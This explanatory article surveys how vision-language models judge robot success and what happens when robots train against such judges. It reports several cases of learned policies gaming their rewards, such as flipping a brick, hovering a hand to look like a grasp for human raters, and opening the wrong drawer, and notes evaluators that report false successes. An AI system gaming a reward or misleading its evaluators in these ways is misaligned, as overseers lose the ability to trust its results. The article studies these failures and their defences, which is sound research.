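Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. A person checked every grade in the test set against the video. Each model's score is the average distance between its grade and the correct one, so lower is better. If grades 1 to 5 were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would score 1.2.

| Model | Average error | Rank |
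|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 3 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before the extra training | 0.89 | 7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 11 |

The averages hide large differences between sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on another of a two-armed robot handling towels. GPT-5 mini came a close second, but it had helped write and filter the labels, so its result is not fully independent.

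The team then used the models to train a real arm. The robot started with a policy that imitated recorded demonstrations and rarely succeeded at either of two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. It practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts, and received a reward at the end of each attempt from a person or from one of two models:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer open |
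|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the robot succeeded 15 times with the person's rewards and 10 times with RoboReward's, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between RoboReward's 10 successes and Gemini's 2. The person gave only 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave grades from 1 to 5, so the experiment compares whole scoring methods, not just their accuracy.

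Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, made some basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the failed attempt, it correctly listed the objects on the table, including a can of green beans. It then described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened.

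### Attempts from fourteen sources

A model can do well on its makers' own recordings by learning patterns specific to one laboratory. Navasardyan and colleagues checked for this by collecting 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and testing 13 models on them. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, without staging or edited recordings. The models only had to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

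The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5 however common failures are. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for Amazon's package picks. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been nearly as accurate. On FailBench's evenly split sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

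The best model overall was Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, at 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from the same company, reached 0.75. All five models built specifically to judge robots did worse than that, and each did worse than the general model its developers had started from:

| Specialised model | Its score | Score of the model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
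| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The models' scores depended more on what they had to detect than on which robot was recorded. On RoboFAC's staged failures, where a robot missed an object or put it in the wrong position, Gemma scored 0.95. On recordings of a robot assembling small parts, no model scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workbench may show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

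Cropping the image helps a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had one model draw a box around the part of the scene that would show whether the robot had succeeded, then gave a second model only what was inside the box. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average score rose by 2.3 points. The change corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The best assembly result in these later experiments, 0.65, came from giving Gemma the image with everything outside the box blacked out. A majority vote among the three strongest models scored only about two points higher than the best single model and took roughly three times as much computation.

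Many of the errors were false successes, in which the model judged a failed attempt to be successful. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the 30 staged kitchen failures in one set during the main test, and 17 in a later run. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma's written reasoning for a sample of its mistakes, and it suggests why these errors happen. Gemma often identified the doubtful point and then assumed the robot had succeeded. After a failed stacking attempt, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly inside the bowl. In a third, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera but lay on the table in two other views, and Gemma reported a success.

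This was an informal reading of one model's reasoning. Not every model has the bias, and RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" to almost everything. Letting a model reason for longer is unlikely to fix the bias, since Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right.

### How RoboReward 8B came first and seventh

RoboReward 8B ranked first of 22 models on its own benchmark but seventh of 13 on FailBench, partly because its own benchmark measures average error in grades, while FailBench measures balanced accuracy. A model that gives every attempt a 4 is off by one grade on both a perfect attempt, which deserves a 5, and a partial attempt, which deserves a 3. An average error of 1 is not much worse than that of many models Lee and colleagues tested. But this model can't tell success from failure, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The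 FailBench paper doesn't state which of RoboReward's grades it counted as a success, and a different cut-off could change the result.

FailBench also labels clips differently. It includes 100 clips from RoboReward's benchmark, counting grade 5 as success and grades 2 and 3 as failure. It leaves out grade 4 as ambiguous and has no clips with grade 1, which covers videos paired with an unrelated task. On these 100 clips, RoboReward 8B scored 0.71, the same as its base model, while Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked 12th on the full RoboReward benchmark, scored 0.86. So the order of the models can reverse when the question becomes yes or no, even on recordings from RoboReward's own collection.

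Most of FailBench's recordings also show robots, camera positions and kinds of failure that RoboReward's training data covers thinly or not at all. Guardian's scores suggest that specialised training can improve a model's judgments on familiar sources but worsen them on unfamiliar ones. Guardian beat the model it was trained from on the two FailBench sources that its developers had published. On the other eleven sources with both successes and failures, it scored 0.60, while the original model scored 0.64.

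### Familiar robots and finished attempts

None of the models in FailBench dates from late 2026, but Chen compared several newer ones in October. RoboJev has 27 billion parameters, and Chen trained it on 52,598 recordings, including failures by real policies. One test used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data. The other used 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that RoboJev had not trained on. The figures are balanced accuracy:

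| Model | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it started from | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The last three models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, received only four frames of each attempt, while RoboJev and its starting model received ten frames plus the final views from other cameras. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, which may have made its results look better than they should. Even so, the pattern matches FailBench. Extra training improved the verdicts on a familiar robot by seven points but did not improve them on unfamiliar robots. A laboratory with one type of robot and fixed cameras can therefore get a good judge by labelling some of its own attempts and training a model on them, but should check the judge again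 after changing the robot.

Comparing finished attempts is easier than judging each one by itself. Liang and colleagues tested this with RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 real-robot videos covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. They ran 27 evaluators on it, including specialised reward models and general models. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

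The scores also work well as a filter. Robometer is a specialised model trained on more than a million recordings, including failures. When Liang and colleagues kept only the tenth of the attempts that it scored highest, every one was a full success. Of the tenth that RoboReward scored highest, 93% were full successes, compared with 47% of a random tenth. An engineer who wants good examples for training can discard many successes, so it doesn't matter if the scores in the middle are unreliable.

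### Scores that follow the clock

While a robot is still working, an evaluator has to judge its progress. If the robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, its progress score should drop at once. For RRM-Bench-1K, people marked the moments when the robot completed something, failed or lost progress. A program turned these marks into a progress curve, and Liang and colleagues compared each evaluator's scores with that curve second by second.

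Of the 17,381 steps at which progress changed, 1,702 were falls. The usual measure of how well an evaluator detects them is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of reported falls that are real, with *recall*, the share of real falls that it reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best result from a single camera was 0.366, again from GPT-6.1 Sol, when it scored all the frames of a video together. About three quarters of the falls it reported were real (precision 0.736), but it reported only about a quarter of all falls (recall 0.244). When it compared two neighbouring frames at a time, recall rose to 0.355 but precision dropped to 0.326.

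Drops are easier to detect than mistakes that look like progress. After a robot dropped an object, the general models reported a decline in progress far more often than usual. When a robot carefully put an object in the wrong place, the general models that scored whole videos reported at most 6% of the declines. The motion looks like a success unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

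Ordinary accuracy also hides all this. A program that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time, while the best of the 27 evaluators reached 86.5%.

A common test of progress scores has the same weakness. It measures how well the score correlates with elapsed time on successful attempts, on the assumption that a robot gets closer to its goal as it works. Liang and colleagues gave this test to a program that ignores the video and reports the share of time that has passed. The program got a perfect 1.000, higher than every real evaluator, but its F1 for detecting falls was zero. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf six seconds into a ten-second video and knocks it off two seconds later. The program reports 60% when the cup is on the shelf, 80% as it falls and 100% when it lies broken on the floor.

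Real evaluators can behave in much the same way. RoboReward had a correlation of 0.81 with time and an F1 of only 0.07, partly because its five coarse grades rarely change from one second to the next. In the bookshelf video, which came from an actual test, the scores from five of nine evaluators dropped almost to zero when the shelf fell. The scores from two others, PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, ended higher than before.

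One cause is the way developers label progress. Marking it by hand in every frame is laborious, so many use elapsed time instead. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labelled them from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. If the robot pauses for the middle third of a demonstration, the labels still rise from about 33% to 67%. After training, the model's estimates came within 20 points of the label 51% of the time, up from 42%. But since the labels measure elapsed time, better agreement with them doesn't show that the model has become better at recognising progress.

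A method called GVL shuffles the frames before the model scores them, so that the model can't use their order as a clue. In Liang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 score for falls of 0.240 with this method and 0.305 with the frames in order, although the prompts also differed. Shuffling also removes the context that helps a model recognise that something has come undone.

The model's scores during an attempt matter for some uses but not others. Someone choosing the best of ten finished attempts needs only the final scores. A robot that should stop after a mistake needs the score to fall when the mistake happens. So does a robot that learns from a reward at every step, because training will push it towards any behaviour that the model scores too highly.

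### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Sometimes the video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded, because the gripper hides the object or a wrist camera turns away just as the robot lets go. The correct verdict is then "can't tell". Liang and colleagues found that about a third of their videos gave only partial evidence, and 28 gave too little to judge the task.

Of 26 evaluators, 24 did worse with poor views than with good views of the same attempts. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when comparing neighbouring frames. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was missing. For the general models, this was partly because the prompt for comparing frames allowed only "better" or "worse" as an answer. The specialised models have no output for missing evidence. ProgressLM,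 which was not part of the test, can answer "unanswerable", but it does so when a video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when the camera is pointing the wrong way.

A probability near 50% can serve the same purpose only if the model's probabilities are reliable, and Chen found that RoboJev's were much less reliable on unfamiliar robots. The average gap between its stated probability and the actual success rate was about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on the others. A 50% can also mean either that the cup is in plain view at the very edge of the shelf and a person has to decide what counts as success, or that the cup is out of sight and somebody has to go and look.

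More cameras reduce the problem. On 205 recordings with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.35 with the main camera to 0.51 with all three. Several specialised models did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a single good view. The benefit depends on the model's design, and Flora-Rewarder, which takes all its views tiled into one picture, gained nothing. Changing which camera came first also changed some verdicts, even though the footage was the same.

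Chen collected 200 videos recorded outside the laboratory and shared by members of the public. One person tried to label each as a success or failure but couldn't tell in 65 of them. RoboJev judged 126 of the other 135 correctly, or 93%. If it guessed on the unclear ones and got half of them right, its accuracy over all 200 would be about 79%, and its output would not show which verdicts were guesses.

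## What happens when a robot is trained against a flawed evaluator?

Suppose an evaluator's only mistake is to report a successful grasp when the gripper is hovering in front of the cup. If that happens in one of every 1,000 ordinary attempts, the evaluator is right 99.9% of the time. But a policy that hovers in every attempt gets a perfect score without ever picking up a cup.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whether or not the score is correct. If hovering is easier to learn than grasping, the robot may well learn to hover instead. The 99.9% figure applies only to the mix of attempts in the test, and training changes the mix of attempts the robot makes.

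Better learning algorithms can make the problem worse because they may find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues make this point in *Specification gaming* (2020), a DeepMind post based on a collection of about 60 cases of reward hacking.

### The flipped brick and the hovering hand

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so the team added shaping rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it.

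The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least three centimetres above the table, which should have been possible only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna identifies in a comment on *Specification gaming* as the bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without grasping the brick.

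Other versions of the reward failed differently. In one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In another, it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues eventually found a combination of rewards that trained the arm to stack the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that the reward for a finished stack was enough alone when they started each practice attempt partway through a successful one.

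Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written formula with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that would explain these choices, using the formula

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Meanwhile, the policy trains to maximise the predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

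A reward learned this way includes the person's mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people comparing the clips saw a flat image and couldn't judge how far the hand was from the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

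The learned reward can also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting human-style comparisons only at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people can penalize new tricks as they appear. But it also takes human time, which an automatic evaluator is supposed to save.

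### Rising scores from trained models

Vision-language models used as rewards can also give a robot credit for a task it hasn't finished. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a general vision-language model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. On a similar task, moving a can, the model marked 26.1% of the clips that ended before the robot had finished as successful. It often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

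An engineer who measures true success would notice this failure immediately, because success stays at zero. It is harder to notice when the robot is also improving at the task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a real arm practise with rewards from RoboReward, and its success rate rose from 20% to 55%. With rewards from their own model, Robometer, it rose to 85%. They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake and ended attempts too early. On a two-stage task, practice with RoboReward's scores brought no improvement.

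### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had the same fault. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

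The arm started with a policy that imitated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained this policy by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. They used several different rewards and kept everything else the same. Robometer's score was its estimate, from eight frames of video, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. For comparison, some runs used the true opening of the middle drawer, which the simulator stores. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs per reward:

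| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points is well within the margin of error, so the true signal raised only success, while all three rewards based on trained models raised both outcomes. The published recipe combines progress scores with a rule that ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In related experiments on the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

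Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained policies is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The difference in their success rates could be due to chance. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the bad habit carries over to a real arm, but not how quickly a real arm would learn it from its own camera images.

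### Why the usual checks missed it

Before training, developers usually check that an evaluator separates successes from failures, and during training they check that the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks here.

The usual measure of separation, called AUROC, is the one Amazon's team used for package picks: how often a random success outscores a random failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. For successes against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure looked good because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily told those apart from successes:

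$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The success rate rose because training turned some of the attempts in which the robot had achieved little into successes, but it turned others into wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen a ten-point gain and probably carried on.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues took videos from several policies and rescored them with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score of videos that showed the middle drawer opening fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer was using the instruction. But when the instruction was "open the top drawer", those videos averaged 0.75, while videos of the top drawer opening averaged 0.60. Robometer could recognise that the robot was opening a drawer, but it didn't reliably connect the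 instruction to the right one.

### How a lower-scoring failure can grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula from the theory of reinforcement learning. Engineers often want a policy to score better without moving too far from its starting behaviour. In an idealised version, training maximises the average score minus β times the distance between the new policy and the old one. Here distance means KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution changes the probability of each possible attempt τ according to its score r:

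$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows larger changes, which means stronger optimisation.

Here is an example with invented scores. Suppose a policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, and the evaluator gives them scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Weight, e^(score/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
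|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.842 | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.627 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 36% |

Wrong-drawer failures almost double, even though each one scores less than a success, because gentle optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average for all attempts, which is 0.31 here. Robometer's real scores followed the same pattern, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

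Under strong optimisation, small differences among the highest scores determine which behaviour dominates. In the invented example, lowering β to 0.02 reduces wrong-drawer failures to 6%, because successes score slightly higher. If wrong-drawer failures scored 0.85 instead of 0.75, they would rise to 91% at the same β, and successes would fall to 9%.

Luo and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind in a simplified version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to steer the policy. In one run of 64 attempts, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an engineer would at least have noticed.

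### A test before training

The rule depends only on the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the evaluator.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace.

If the wrong-object failures score higher, the rule predicts that training will make them more common. The test used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

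Luo and colleagues tried the rule on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a second cube of nearly the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced correct ones. When the wrong cube was in the position that Robometer scored higher, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success eliminated them.

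The researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks for two other arrangements. In both, training against Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero, and success rose to at least 84%. One of these was the harmful arrangement with the two cubes swapped. Robometer's bias toward one position now happened to favour the right cube, so a good result in one layout doesn't show that the evaluator can identify the cube.

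The swapped arrangement also shows why the fourth step needs care. Wrong stacks there scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. An engineer who compared the wrong stacks with the average, as on the drawer task, would have raised a false alarm. The engineer therefore has to work out how the policy makes its choices before applying the rule.

Luo and colleagues used the test in nine studies, and its predictions were right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. However, all nine studies involved the same two tasks, and the test predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For one reward, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but the actual increase was 16.

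More seriously, the test covers only mistakes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes. If the robot never puts its hand between the camera and the object under that policy, there are no such attempts to score, but it could still learn to do this during training.

### Putting the other drawer back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, a program takes the eight moments that Robometer scores and moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. It then renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same place but the drawer back where it began.

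Moving the objects back and rendering the images again before scoring lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the scores of successes. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true opening. In the harmful cube arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them.

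Simpler repairs failed. One withheld the reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so those earned no reward under this rule, and training on it reduced success to 25 of 512 attempts. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either, because wrong-drawer failures had already begun to rise at the first checkpoint.

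The re-rendering repair needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it can't correct the score of a real video. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a vase while opening the drawer, the program puts the vase back before Robometer scores the images. If a task requires the robot to move something that the instruction doesn't mention, the program would undo that step too.

Gumbsch and colleagues correct the evaluator without a simulator by rewriting the vision-language model's instruction and leaving the model unchanged. A second model proposes more precise wording, such as a description of exactly where the object must end up, and a program keeps the new wording if it leads to fewer errors on a few human demonstrations. On the can task, this reduced false successes from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The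 team accepted this because they considered false successes more harmful to training. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percentage points higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original.

The zero comes from the same successful demonstrations that the program used to choose the wording, where the only examples of failure are the moments before the robot finished. These examples can teach the model to wait until the can is in place, but they include no attempts with the wrong can. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also learn from successful demonstrations, but they score each movement by how well it matches the change a successful robot would produce next. They report less reward hacking than with progress scores.

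### Choosing among finished attempts

An evaluator can also pick the best of several finished attempts, or choose recordings for a robot to imitate, instead of serving as a reward for trial and error. These uses are less likely to amplify its mistakes, because choosing from a fixed set can't produce new behavior that earns undeserved high scores. In one test described earlier, every attempt in the top tenth of Robometer's scores was a full success.

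Recordings chosen this way can improve a policy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to find useful segments in unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then trained policies on them for two tasks. On average, these policies succeeded 4.5 times as often as those from the best alternative method. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to recorded movements with better progress scores, which worked better than ordinary imitation in all four of their real-robot tasks.

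Still, the highest scores have to be right. Take the invented shares and scores again, and suppose an engineer keeps the highest-scoring of ten attempts. If a success scores 0.8 and a wrong-drawer failure 0.75, the engineer gets a success whenever there is at least one among the ten:

$$1 - 0.83^{10} \approx 84\%$$

The chance of getting a wrong-drawer failure is about 13%, slightly lower than with a random attempt. If wrong-drawer failures score 0.85 instead, the engineer gets one whenever the ten attempts include one, so the chance rises to 78%.

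Robometer sometimes ranked failures above successes on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts by Robometer score, drawn from a second starting policy and from policies trained from it. The robot had opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the top 16 attempts and in 156 of the top 256.

If a robot repeatedly makes new attempts and trains on the highest-scoring ones, selection gradually becomes optimisation. Even one round can increase failures. While preparing the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues trained it on recordings weighted by Robometer's scores, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. These numbers are small, though, and the policy had already trained against RoboReward. Selection also makes such mistakes easier for a person to catch, because watching 16 selected videos takes a few minutes, while a single training run in this study produced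 5,040.

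## Can robots learn a task without a hand-written cost, and who then scores them?

An engineer who trusts neither a formula nor a trained evaluator can show the robot what to do. In *imitation learning*, operators steer the robot through the task many times, and a network learns to choose the action the operator chose for each observation. For recorded observations o and actions a, a simple version of the training problem is

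$$\min_\theta \sum_{(o,\,a)} \left\| \pi_\theta(o) - a \right\|^2$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. This is still a cost, but nobody has to rewrite it for a new task. The same formula trains a robot to wipe a table or to knock over a vase, depending on the recordings. The operators now judge success, by keeping the recordings that went well and deleting the rest.

A policy trained by imitation can drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If it has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable slip at each step, only 37% of attempts get through 100 steps without one. More demonstrations don't always help. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a robot trained by imitation to flip an object in a pan succeeded in 47% of attempts after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200. Imitation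 also copies the operator's pace, so if the operator hesitates, the robot learns to hesitate too.

### Working backwards to a cost

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses demonstrations to find a cost that would make the person's behaviour a good choice, and then optimises the robot's movements for that cost. In the example of the 64-square-centimetre coffee stain, successive passes of the cloth removed 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 square centimetres, and each pass added w points to the cost. The owner doesn't have to state w, because its range can be inferred from when they stop wiping. If they stop after four passes, the fourth must have been worth w points and a fifth would not have been, so w lies between 2 and 4. For a café owner who stops after two passes, w lies between 8 and 16.

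The inference depends on the engineer's assumptions. The engineer chose stained area and number of passes as the only terms, so the cost inferred from a demonstration on a bare table still doesn't account for jigsaws. If the owner stopped because the phone rang, the estimate of w is wrong. Many costs can also explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among costs.

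Preference learning, which Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, infers a reward from people's comparisons of clips, so those people judge success. It suits movements that nobody can demonstrate by remote control. A reward learned from either demonstrations or comparisons is still a trained evaluator that a policy can exploit.

### A person, a small classifier and a 3D mouse

HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues built, keeps a person beside the robot during training. It works in four steps:

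1. An operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes.
2. A small network learns to tell them apart from camera images.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward only when the network detects success, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck.

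The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, though always answering "failure" would be right 83% of the time on the same mix of examples. But it has to recognise only one task, in images cropped to the relevant part of the scene, and the team collected extra examples where it made mistakes. A person also watches the practice, so a trick that fools the classifier would probably be noticed before long.

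The comparison below is with imitation learning that used the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Each success rate comes from 100 trials:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
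| Fitting a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, imitation succeeded in an average of 49.7% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 100%. HIL-SERL also took 5.4 seconds per attempt, against 9.6 for imitation. It is faster because later rewards count for less, so the policy gets more reward by finishing sooner.

The corrections greatly improved results on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard part, though it flipped the object in the pan every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every trial on all three tasks. The person therefore does much of the searching as well as defining success, and on some tasks also puts the parts back after each attempt.

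### Learning from labelled attempts

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts the task, a person labels the whole attempt a success or a failure, and a program converts the label into a reward for each step:

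$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{every other step} \end{cases}$$

C is a large number, so a failure is much worse than a slow success. A second network, the value function, learns from these rewards to predict how many steps remain until success. Its predictions show which movements helped. Suppose it predicts 600 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has spent 50 steps and come 100 steps closer, so the *advantage* of what it did is

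$$-50 - 500 + 600 = +50$$

If the robot drops a sleeve instead and the prediction rises to 620, the advantage is −70.

The policy then trains on all the recorded movements, good and bad, each labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The team sets the threshold between the two labels for each task, and an operator's corrections always count as positive. When the robot works, the program gives the policy the positive label to prompt the better kind of movement.

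People's job here is fairly easy because they judge the whole attempt and don't have to find when it went wrong. The value function does that, and it can be mistaken. But people add new labels in each round of practice, so a movement that only looks like progress should stop scoring well once the attempts that contain it fail.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except the harder laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured with button-up shirts. In a separate test, they trained the robot not to fold a T-shirt with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. They also ran an espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

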